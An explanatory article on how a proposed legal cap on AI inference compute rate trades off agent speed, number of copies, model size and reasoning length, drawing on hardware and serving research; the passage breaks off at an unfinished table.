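# How a cap on inference compute rate trades off AI speed, number of copies, model size and length of reasoning

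## What is a cap on inference compute rate, and in what ways can it be spent?

A cap on inference compute rate is a proposed legal limit on how many arithmetic operations per second an artificial intelligence system may perform while it runs. Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to training, which produces the model. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A rate cap limits FLOP per second (FLOP/s), whereas a training limit applies to total FLOP. The best-known figure for a rate cap is 10^20 FLOP/s.

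An operator under such a cap can run a few copies of a model very fast or many copies at an ordinary speed, and the model can be small or large. How much compute each choice uses depends on how a language model produces text.

### How a language model uses arithmetic

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes through the model, which have to happen in order because each pass needs the token that the previous one produced. A stream is one running instance of a model that writes one sequence in this way. A person chatting with a model occupies one stream, and so does an AI agent working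 alone on a programming task, even if it writes for hours.

The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In each pass, the chip multiplies nearly every weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. These two operations give the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2×10^11 FLOP to write a token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. For these models, the estimate counts only active parameters, the weights used to compute a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, therefore also needs about 2×10^11 FLOP per token.

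Each stream also uses computing capacity to process its context, the earlier tokens that the model can use when it generates the next one. The model compares each new token with the earlier ones, so the arithmetic per token grows with the length of the context. This adds little at short contexts but can become the larger part of the arithmetic at very long ones. The chips store a record of the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole text, and they read it from memory for every new token. Reading a prompt takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as writing, although the chips can process the prompt's tokens in parallel.

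Fetching the weights from memory takes much longer than doing one token's worth of arithmetic on them. Operators therefore advance many streams together in each pass, and the number of streams is the batch size. Batching saves time and chips, but a hundred streams in one batch still need a hundred times the FLOP of a single stream.

### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposed two hard limits on AI computation in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 online essay Keep the Future Human. He wants governments to cap the total computation behind any output of an AI model, most of which would normally be training, at 10^27 FLOP, and the rate at which a system computes its outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies that build and host models would have to report their computation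 starting at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, with good-faith estimates every quarter at first and cryptographic proof later. Users would not have to report anything.

Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model over either limit would be illegal until an international agreement lifted the cap. Any cluster of closely linked chips capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

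Aguirre's stated reason is practical. *Keep the Future Human* calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, but one that is "concretely measurable and verifiable". It also calls such limits "a somewhat blunt tool", since compute stands in for capability and capability in turn for risk. This argument supports a cap on total computation better than a cap on the rate. Aguirre relies on the fact that larger training runs have reliably produced more capable models, but he offers no similar evidence for the FLOP/s of a running system. His earlier argument for limiting the rate, in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), was that people cannot stay meaningfully in the loop of a system that operates dramatically faster than they do. That argument applies only to speed, which is one of several things that FLOP/s measures.

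The first essay, from 2023, left both limits unspecified, as N and M, though in one comparison Aguirre used a cutoff of 10^16 FLOP/s, the top of the range he then thought sufficient for a machine to process text at human speed. The 2025 cap is ten thousand times higher. It also applies to a system of connected networks and other software, rather than to a given neural network as in 2023, so it covers teams of agents. The online text of Keep the Future Human still gave 10^27, 10^20 and 10^18 in April 2026.

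Aguirre expects regulators to adjust the figures, lowering them if algorithms improve. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, the requirement would fall about a hundredfold in five years, and 10^20 FLOP/s would then achieve what takes 10^22 FLOP/s today. He concedes that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long at that pace.

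Most other proposals limit something other than the inference compute rate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training with FLOP thresholds, using chip tracking to verify compliance. A limit on cluster size could be enforced with chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, one of Aguirre's hardware measures.

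In 2026 the debate turned to "pacing" AI development, but none of the following proposals caps the FLOP/s of a running system. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing. One of the group's own options is to require companies to spend at least about 70% of their compute on serving outside customers, which would push them to do more inference. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers, including his own company Anthropic, to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His November sequel adds a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).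 Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes moving compute away from capabilities research and towards customers and safety work.

### What counts as the rate

Aguirre builds his definition in Keep the Future Human from the "compute causal graph" of an output, meaning all the computations whose results could have changed that output, including those that trained the model. The sum of them is the Output Compute. The Inference Compute Rate is the growth of Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between the two:

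Inference Compute Rate = compute used to produce the next output ÷ interval between the outputs

Training drops out of the rate because the same training stands behind both outputs.

A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes a single stream of 50 tokens per second uses 2×10^11 FLOP per token, or 10^13 FLOP/s. Measured over whole answers of 1,000 tokens, the stream uses 2×10^14 FLOP every 20 seconds, which is the same rate. Whether the rate is measured per token or per answer matters only when the system runs in bursts. A system that produced one output an hour could run at ten times the cap for six minutes, stand idle for 54, and still comply, because its average over the hour would equal the cap.

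For a single network that runs at a steady rate, Aguirre approximates the defined rate by the total speed of the cluster that does the inference. An inspector can check the cluster's speed far more easily, but it may be very different from the defined rate. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 of these streams for 10,000 unrelated customers. One customer's stream can't affect another's answer, so the causal graph of each answer contains only its own stream, at 10^13 FLOP/s, while the cluster as a whole performs 10^17 FLOP/s.

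If the same 10,000 streams instead form a swarm, working on one goal and exchanging results, each stream's computations can alter what the others write, so the graph includes all of them. Read strictly, the definition would apply the cap to the swarm's combined arithmetic but count each unconnected customer separately, even though the chips do the same amount of work in both cases. Cluster speed is the same for both. The strict reading seems closer to the purpose of the cap, since many separate chats are hardly one AI system. But it would require someone to establish which streams had influenced which, and an operator would have a strong incentive to claim that its agents had not influenced each other.

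### The accounting identity

For whatever set of streams the law treats as one system, the rate is a product of three numbers:

rate used = streams × tokens per second per stream × FLOP per token

The compute rate is the product of the number of streams (concurrency), the tokens per second within each stream (serial speed), and the arithmetic operations per token. The first two factors multiplied together give the throughput of the whole system. Model size affects the third, which is about twice the number of active parameters plus the context term. This identity holds by definition for any system, provided that the token count includes the tokens the model reads and the total includes the arithmetic of any other software in the system. If streams differ in speed or model size, the rate is the sum of each stream's product.

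With contexts short enough to ignore, a budget of 10^20 FLOP/s allows the following.

| Active parameters | FLOP per token | Tokens per second per stream | Streams under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2×10^11 | 50 | 10 million |
| 100 billion | 2×10^11 | 500 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 2×10^12 | 50 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 2×10^12 | 500 | 100,000 |

By arithmetic alone, running agents ten times faster cuts the number of copies to a tenth, and so does using a model ten times larger. Aguirre took human thought to run at about 7 tokens per second. At that pace, the cap allows about 70 million streams of the smaller model. It would also allow a single stream at 500 million tokens per second, though no existing hardware comes near that speed.

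Reasoning depth, the number of tokens a model writes one after another towards a single answer, does not appear in the identity. A stream that writes D tokens at v tokens per second and c FLOP per token takes D/v seconds and uses D×c FLOP. Its compute rate is therefore v×c FLOP/s, regardless of D. The example stream needs 20 seconds for a chain of 1,000 tokens and a little over two days for a chain of 10 million, but it runs at 10^13 FLOP/s in both cases, one ten-millionth of the cap.

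Lengthening a chain of reasoning at a constant speed slowly raises the compute rate, but only because each new token has more text before it and so takes more FLOP. To avoid this, the operator can let the stream slow down a little, or have the model summarise its work and drop the older text. An operator who can wait can therefore run very long chains without a higher rate, but one who needs the result sooner has to raise the serial speed, which raises the compute rate accordingly.

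Aguirre's limit on total compute also restricts very long reasoning, because the 10^27 FLOP cover everything behind an output. A system running at the full 10^20 FLOP/s, with all its streams feeding one result, would reach the limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and sooner because training counts toward the total. A single stream at 10^13 FLOP/s would take about three million years. Under the rules in *Keep the Future Human*, the count also stops at any point where a human has significantly changed the input. In practice, then, the limit would eventually constrain only huge projects that run autonomously.

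### Achieved rate and rated capacity

The identity uses the achieved rate, which is the number of operations per second that the chips actually perform. Chip makers publish the maximum number of operations per second that a chip could perform, and the sum of these maximums over a cluster is its rated capacity. When a language model runs, the achieved rate can be far below the rated capacity because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

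An invented example shows how much the choice between rated capacity and achieved rate matters. A cluster has 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s, for a total rated capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s. (Aguirre gives the same cluster size for his reporting threshold.) It runs 10,000 streams of the model with 100 billion active parameters at 50 tokens per second each, so the achieved rate is 10^17 FLOP/s, a tenth of the rated capacity. To get faster agents, the operator then cuts the load to 100 streams, and each speeds up to 200 tokens per second. The achieved rate falls to 4×10^15 FLOP/s, or 0.4% of the rated capacity.

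Suppose the law caps rated capacity at 10^20 FLOP/s. The operator may then have 100 such clusters however it uses them, and they can run either 1 million ordinary streams or 10,000 fast ones. A fourfold gain in speed therefore reduces the number of copies by 99%. If the law caps the achieved rate instead, the operator may have 1,000 clusters with the ordinary load, which run 10 million streams, or 25,000 clusters with the fast load, which run 2.5 million. The same gain in speed now reduces the number of copies by 75%, exactly as the identity predicts. However, the fast load would require 25 million chips, so the operator would probably run out of money or available chips before it reached the legal cap.

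Aguirre's proposal defines the Inference Compute Rate by the compute actually used, but its permission rule applies to clusters "capable of executing" 10^18 FLOP/s, which is a measure of capacity. The cluster approximation could mean either, depending on whether the inspector measures a cluster's use or checks its rated capacity.

A chip's rated capacity depends on numerical precision, because the chip performs more operations per second on numbers with fewer digits. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 16-bit precision, which he had suggested as the standard in 2023, a B200 is only a little more than twice as fast as an H100. The tenfold gap appears only when the B200 works at a much lower precision. Dean and Larsen instead log GPU-hours, the time a workload occupies a chip. A chip that spends most of an hour waiting for memory still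 counts for the full hour, so their measure behaves more like rated capacity.

The distinction also exposes a mistake in the 2023 essay, where Aguirre estimated that running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at the pace of human thought takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He relied on two leaked figures. The first was that satisfactory speed required about 128 Nvidia A100 chips, which have a combined rated capacity of roughly 4×10^16 FLOP/s. The second was that GPT-4 used 560 trillion FLOP per token, which comes to about 4×10^15 FLOP/s at 7 tokens per second. The second figure almost certainly should have been 560 billion, even though it seems to agree fairly well with the first. At 2 FLOP per parameter, 560 trillion FLOP per token would mean 280 trillion active parameters, which is not believable for GPT-4.

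At 560 billion FLOP per token, one stream at human pace needs about 4×10^12 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of what the 128 chips could perform. Using that many chips makes sense for serving a large batch of users quickly. With the corrected figure, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about 25 million copies of GPT-4 thinking at human pace, rather than the roughly 25,000 implied by the leaked figure.

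## What determines how fast a single AI agent can run?

In late 2026, leading models on ordinary service generate roughly 50 to 70 tokens per second per stream, and the fastest specialized hardware reaches about 2,000. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate 500 million tokens per second. A single stream runs far slower than that because most of its time goes to fetching weights from memory and passing partial results between chips, and a count of arithmetic operations includes neither delay.

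### Reading the weights on one chip

Most AI chips keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. The processor can hold only a tiny part of the weights, so it has to read them all again for every new token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates the resulting speed for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 chip. If arithmetic were the only limit, the chip could generate on the order of 10,000 tokens per second. But the weights take up 14 gigabytes, and reading them takes about 7 milliseconds, so a single stream gets only about 145 tokens per second and the arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time.

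Ege Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, put this into a formula. For one chip, with short contexts and a model that uses all its weights for every token:

time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, so the first term, pN/B, is the time it takes to read the weights once. The second term, 2bN/C, is the time it takes to do 2 FLOP per parameter for each of the b streams in the batch, where C is the chip's arithmetic speed in FLOP/s. Only the larger term counts because the chip can calculate with the weights it already has while it fetches the next ones.

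An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 16 gigabytes of weights at that precision. For each token in a single stream, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 16 microseconds. The chip therefore generates about 206 tokens per second for that stream and uses 0.3% of its rated FLOP/s.

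More streams can join the batch without slowing the first one, until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting the two terms equal gives the critical batch size:

b* = pC/2B

The number of parameters cancels out. For 16-bit weights on an H100, b* is 2 × 10^15 ÷ (2 × 3.3×10^12), or about 300. Below 300 streams, each stream runs as fast as it would alone. At 600 streams, the arithmetic takes 9.6 milliseconds, so each stream runs at half speed and the chip's total output is no higher than at 300.

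Storing each weight in fewer bits speeds up a single stream because the chip has less to read. The number of operations per token stays the same, and so does the third factor of the accounting identity. Even so, one chip is slow for a large model. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), no HBM chip can exceed a few tens of tokens per second for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Dividing bandwidth by weight size also explains the speed of models on phones. A phone's memory limits an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight to about 19 tokens per second, however fast the phone's AI processor is.

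In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the experts, which are interchangeable blocks of weights. For a lone stream, the chips read only the active weights. Different tokens in a batch need different experts, so as the batch grows, the chips soon have to read nearly all of them. If each token uses a tenth of the experts at random, Erdil's formula implies that the chips read 65% of them for a batch of 10 streams and over 99% for a batch of 50. A large batch therefore requires reading about ten times as many expert weights per pass as a lone stream, although the arithmetic per token is the same. The critical batch size also rises about tenfold, to around 3,000 on an H100.

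### Why more chips stop helping

An operator can split the weights across several chips that read their shares at the same time, so ten chips cut the reading time to a tenth. But each chip then holds only part of each table of weights and produces partial sums. The chips have to exchange these sums and add them up, an operation called an all-reduce, before the next step can begin.

A language model is a stack of layers that run in order, and Erdil counts four steps per layer that each need an exchange. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its chips must complete 320 exchanges for every token. When many chips share a model, it is most efficient to cut the weight tables along both rows and columns, so that each exchange involves only about the square root of the number of chips. If these chips pass their sums around a ring, the exchange takes 2(√n − 1) hops. With a batch no larger than the critical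 size, the formula becomes:

time per token = 2Lrt(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

Here n is the number of chips, L the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer (four) and t the delay per hop, which Erdil takes to be 1 microsecond. The reading time shrinks as chips are added, but the exchange time grows. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, the formula gives these results:

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
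|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 88 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 153 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 82 |

Beyond 26 chips the stream slows down, so even an operator with unlimited money would stop there. The fastest number of chips is the point where one more chip adds as much exchange time as it saves in reading time. Differentiating the formula with respect to n and setting the result to zero gives:

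n* = (pN / LrtB)^(2/3)

If Llama 3 70B's weights fitted in a single chip's memory, which they don't, the chip would need 42.8 milliseconds to read them. Lrt is 0.32 milliseconds, so the ratio is about 134, and 134^(2/3) is about 26. The bottom rows of the table are too pessimistic, since Erdil notes that an operator with very many chips would connect them as a tree, which needs fewer hops than a ring.

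The formula gives Llama 3 8B a maximum of 966 tokens per second, on 11 chips. The maximum for Google's PaLM-540B, which has 540 billion parameters, is 86 tokens per second on 79 chips. For GPT-4, it is 56 on 173 chips, if a leaked description of the model's design is right. These theoretical limits apply only to H100s at short contexts and assume that the model writes one token per pass. Erdil expects real services to fall below them.

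### The square-root rule

For large models, the time per token at the best number of chips is approximately:

minimum time ≈ 3 × (Lrt)^(2/3) × (pN/B)^(1/3)

The minimum time per token would rise with the cube root of model size if the number of layers stayed fixed. But larger models usually have more layers, which require more exchanges. Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the parameter count N, as it roughly did in a set of models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022. The layers then contribute a factor of N^(1/6) and the weights a factor of N^(1/3), so the minimum time per token grows with N^(1/2). A model four times larger therefore runs at half the speed.

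Erdil checks the rule against the best times that Pope and colleagues reported in 2022 for three PaLM models on Google's own chips. The models took 4 milliseconds per token at 8 billion parameters, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 milliseconds for the middle model and 33 for the largest. The rule also fits the speeds at which companies served Meta's models on Nvidia chips in 2024. Starting from 400 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model, it predicts 135 for the 70-billion model and 56 for the 405-billion model, in line with the fastest services.

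This is good agreement for a simple formula, though it is partly luck. Erdil warns that the formula leaves out several effects that should make large models even slower, and that other omitted effects seem to offset them. The formula also applies only to models that use all their weights for each token, which many of the largest models no longer do.

On this hardware, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would not slow any single agent, because even the fastest possible stream would use very little of it. PaLM-540B at 86 tokens per second performs about 9×10^13 FLOP/s, roughly a millionth of the cap. Under the rule, top speed falls with the square root of model size, while the arithmetic per token rises in proportion to size, so the compute rate of a stream at top speed grows with the square root of size. A model a hundred times larger than PaLM would therefore use about ten times as many FLOP/s, or roughly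 a hundred-thousandth of the cap.

Doubling memory bandwidth cuts the minimum time per token by only about 20%, whereas halving the delay per hop cuts it by 37%. Erdil's more detailed calculation puts the maximum speed of a single stream from Llama 3 70B, with 8-bit weights, at 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, an increase of less than 50% over two new generations of chips.

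### Fixed delays in real systems

The simple formula includes only a delay of 1 microsecond per hop. The detailed version adds 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange between chips and 4 microseconds to start each calculation on a chip. For a model with 80 layers, these delays alone total about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit the stream to about 290 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. Delays are longer with other software settings. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a plain-language summary of Erdil's work, gives a start-up delay of 30 microseconds for one common Nvidia protocol, even when the chips exchange a single byte.

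Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured how much fixed delays matter on a single chip. He ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one stream at a time, on four kinds of Nvidia chip. With a short context, one of the models reached 81% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows on the L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, but only 27% on the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth.

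Chen attributes the H100's gap to the time the computer's main processor takes to launch each small calculation on the chip, which is about the same for fast and slow chips. To test this, he recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it as a single command. This made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, which fits his explanation. But it closed less than a third of the H100's gap, so launch delays can't account for all of it. Chen also used general-purpose software, and a company that sells fast inference would tune its own much further.

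In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) calculated how fast a model might run if the delays were much shorter. This is also a calculation rather than a test. They assume that an exchange among more than 16 chips takes only 1.5 microseconds, while Erdil's ring would take about 20 for 128 chips. With 128 chips and current HBM, they get a maximum of 776 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 3 405B, compared with 122 in Erdil's detailed calculation for H100s. Their chips also have somewhat faster memory, but most of the difference comes from the shorter exchanges.

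Faster memory then becomes useful. Davies and colleagues estimate that about four times the bandwidth would allow speeds of 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, provided that exchanges stay near 1 microsecond. They conclude that hardware alone won't be enough to exceed 10,000 tokens per second. Developers would also need smaller models, shorter contexts or a way to produce several tokens in parallel.

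### Drafting with a smaller model

Speculative decoding can speed up a large model by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass. Because the drafted tokens already exist, it can process them in parallel, as it does with a prompt, and the chips read its weights only once.

The software compares the probabilities that the two models gave each drafted token. If the large model gave the token at least as high a probability as the small one did, the software keeps it. Otherwise, the software keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token from a corrected version of the large model's probabilities. The finished text has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so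 the speedup doesn't reduce quality.

If each drafted token has a chance α of acceptance and the draft has γ tokens, a round produces on average:

tokens per round = (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α)

Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and drafts of five tokens, a round yields 3.4 tokens on average. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds in the large model and 1 millisecond in the small one, a round takes 15 milliseconds. That is about 4.5 milliseconds per token, or 2.2 times as fast as the large model alone.

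In Erdil's table, using Llama 3 8B to draft tokens for Llama 3.1 405B raises the larger model's speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second at roughly the same cost per token. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil gives a gain of 66% in the text, but his table shows a rise from 69 to 95 tokens per second, which is 38%. The gain is smaller for the 70B model because the draft model is closer to it in size, so drafting uses up more of the time saved.

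Drafting also uses extra arithmetic. In the example with five-token drafts, the large model processes five tokens for every 3.4 that it keeps, and the small model adds its own arithmetic. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the total is about 50% more FLOP per token. Erdil calls the extra arithmetic negligible when the small model needs much less of it than the large one, but he leaves out the rejected tokens. Those tokens hardly matter to an operator whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but they would count in full under a cap on the achieved compute rate. A stream that runs 2.2 times as fast with 50% more arithmetic per token uses 3.4 times the compute rate.

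### Keeping the weights on the chip

The other way to speed up a stream is to replace HBM with static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. SRAM is much faster to read, but it takes up so much space that little of it fits on a chip. A chip from the company Groq reads up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times as fast as an H100, but it holds only 230 megabytes. Llama 3 70B at 16 bits would need more than 600 of these chips. In Erdil's comparison, Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia chips, close to the speedup the cube-root rule gives for 24 times the bandwidth.

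Cerebras, another chip company, builds each processor from an entire silicon wafer, which makes room for 44 gigabytes of SRAM. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) describes how Cerebras spreads a model's layers over several wafers, which each token passes through in turn. Adding wafers makes room for a larger model but doesn't speed up an individual token, because the token still has to go through every layer. However, while one stream's token is on the second wafer, the first wafer can process a token from another stream.

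In February 2026, OpenAI used Cerebras hardware to run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a specialised programming model, at more than 1,000 tokens per second (Edwards, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, 2026). In August it extended this to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable general model, announcing speeds of up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the model's standard speed, for a small group of customers (OpenAI, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). If GPT-5.6 Sol had 100 billion active parameters (OpenAI hasn't published the number), one stream at 750 tokens per second would use 1.5×10^14 FLOP/s, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow more than 600,000 such streams.

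Amazon has gone further by splitting the work between two kinds of chip. One reads the prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and an SRAM chip then writes the answer. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports Amazon's claim that its coding model Ergo writes up to 2,200 tokens per second on this system, compared with just over 400 on the first chip alone. Both numbers come from the seller, but they compare the hardware fairly cleanly because the model is the same. Amazon released the system as a limited preview on 1 December.

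Chips with ordinary memory can also generate text faster than most services do. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that speed for a single session on one of Nvidia's racks of 72 closely linked chips. The same rack had reached 596 tokens per second about a month earlier, so the improvement probably came from software.

### Writing several tokens at once

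A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and revises the whole block over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. It can therefore need far fewer passes than there are tokens. Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception, was the fastest of 87 models in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which used measurements from June. It wrote 1,075 tokens per second, three times as many as the runner-up, an open model from OpenAI.

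Diffusion can use far more arithmetic per token. If a model revises a block of 100 tokens in 20 passes, it needs only a fifth as many passes as an ordinary model, but it processes each token 20 times. At the same model size, a stream that ran five times faster this way would use 100 times the compute rate. Under a rate cap, diffusion would therefore be an inefficient way to gain speed, unless the model is small or needs very few passes.

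Other methods make a stream faster with less arithmetic. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists many, including training a small model to imitate a large one, merging several layers into a wider one, and building the weights permanently into a chip. It starts from a programming task that takes 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware and guesses that all the methods together might cut this to about 10 milliseconds. No one has shown that the gains multiply in this way, and some of the methods would probably make the model less capable. They still matter for a cap, because a smaller model can make a stream faster without increasing its FLOP/s, and can even reduce it.

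### Speeds in late 2026

Most people still use models at much lower speeds. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, defines output speed in *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* as the tokens received per second after the first piece of the answer arrives. By this measure, it recorded 71 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at its highest reasoning setting. Another of its readings for the same model was 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran at 68 in February, according to Edwards, and OpenAI's figures imply about 54 for GPT-5.6 Sol on standard service.

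Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, writes up to 30% faster than the previous version and has an optional fast mode that runs at up to 2.5 times its normal speed, according to figures collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fast modes like this cost more because the operator can serve fewer streams on the same chips.

The ordinary speeds are partly a business decision. Erdil points out that a provider may choose a slower setup because it is cheaper per token and customers have little use for more speed. These speeds are therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent could run if its operator prioritized speed.

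### Tools and waiting

Besides writing, an agent spends time reading its input, calling tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and waiting for outside systems to respond. As Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out, the advertised token speed includes none of this time. Even a simple question involves a wait. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra took 2.46 seconds to begin its answer, longer than it would need to write 100 tokens at 54 per second.

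The best available clue to how much this matters for agents is a test by Cerebras. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a set of office and professional tasks, at standard speed and in Ultrafast mode. The fast version writes up to 14 times faster, but Er reports that it finished the work only 5.6 times faster. If the writing really did speed up 14-fold and nothing else did, these two numbers are enough to work out the split:

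1 ÷ 5.6 = w ÷ 14 + (1 − w)

Here w is the share of the original time that the agent spent writing, about 88%. The other 12% went to tools, waiting and everything else. In the fast version, these other activities take up about 65% of the elapsed time. Even an infinitely fast model would finish the tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard one.

This is a rough estimate from a seller's own test. OpenAI's 14-fold figure is a maximum, and if writing actually became ten times faster, the other activities took about 9% of the original time and half of the new total. Their share also depends on the task. An agent that waits an hour for a test to finish gains almost nothing from faster token generation, while one that solves a mathematical problem without tools gains almost the full speedup.

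Developers can also shorten the rest of the work. In a simulation of computer tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed the software that connects its models to a computer, and this change and the new model together made a set of web tasks 1.9 times faster. An agent can finish sooner by taking fewer steps or using faster tools, without generating more tokens per second. While it waits for a tool, it uses almost no arithmetic, so the operator can give its place on the chips to another agent.

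## How many copies must be given up to make one agent faster?

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s limits how much text all of an operator's agents can write together, but hardly affects how fast any one of them can write. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so the cap allows 5×10^8 tokens per second in total, enough for 5 million streams at 100 tokens per second. Each stream performs 2×10^13 FLOP/s, about 2% of the rated speed of one H100 chip. Even at 2,000 tokens per second, close to the fastest that specialized hardware reaches, a stream performs only 4×10^14 FLOP/s, or 40% of an H100's rated speed, so a cap would have to be below the rated speed of a single chip to slow it.

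An operator who is already at the cap can make agents faster only by running fewer of them. The number it loses depends on what the law counts. Under a cap on the achieved rate, copies fall in proportion to speed, as the accounting identity predicts. Under a cap on rated capacity, idle arithmetic counts too:

streams = cap × utilization ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second)

Utilization is the share of their rated arithmetic speed that the chips achieve. It usually falls as agents run faster, and the more steeply it falls, the more copies must be given up to speed up one agent.

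### When only the operations performed count

Under a cap on the achieved rate, speeding up each stream from 100 to 400 tokens per second cuts the number of streams from 5 million to 1.25 million, and total output stays at 5×10^8 tokens per second. Speculative decoding lowers total output because the computation spent on rejected drafts also counts toward the cap. If drafting adds 50% to the arithmetic per token, the cap allows only about 830,000 streams at 400 tokens per second, and total output falls by a third.

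Drafting sacrifices much less output under a cap on rated capacity than under a cap on achieved compute, because rated capacity already includes idle arithmetic. In Erdil's calculations, the drafting that doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B raises the cost only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. That cost is all chip rental, so the same chips produce about 11% less text. Operators would therefore have good reason to use drafting under a cap on rated capacity and to avoid it under a cap on achieved compute.

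### Steinhardt's exchange rate

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, worked out how much arithmetic a faster stream wastes in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022). He treats a pass through the model as a series of multiplications by large square tables of weights. The operator cuts each table into blocks and gives one block to each chip. If a block has m rows and m columns and the batch contains b streams, each chip has three jobs per multiplication:

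- send and receive 4mb bytes
- read or write 4mb + 2m² bytes of memory
- perform 2m²b FLOP

The three jobs run at the same time, so the slowest one determines how long each multiplication takes. Suppose all three take equally long, and the operator then halves both m and b. The traffic and the memory reads fall to a quarter, while the arithmetic falls to an eighth. Each multiplication now takes a quarter of the time, and the arithmetic units are busy for only half of that time. But each table now has four times as many blocks, so it takes four times as many chips to serve half as many streams. Each stream therefore runs four times as fast but uses eight times as much hardware.

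Shrinking the blocks and the batch by a factor of k instead of 2 gives the general rule:

k³ copies can become one copy that runs k² times as fast

With k = 5, for example, 125 copies become one copy that is 25 times as fast. The hardware's total output falls by a factor of k, so each token takes k times as much hardware time. The table applies the rule to the model with 100 billion active parameters, starting from the ideal case in which the model runs at 100 tokens per second and the chips waste no arithmetic.

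| Tokens per second per stream | Streams under an achieved cap | Streams under a rated cap |
|---|---|---|
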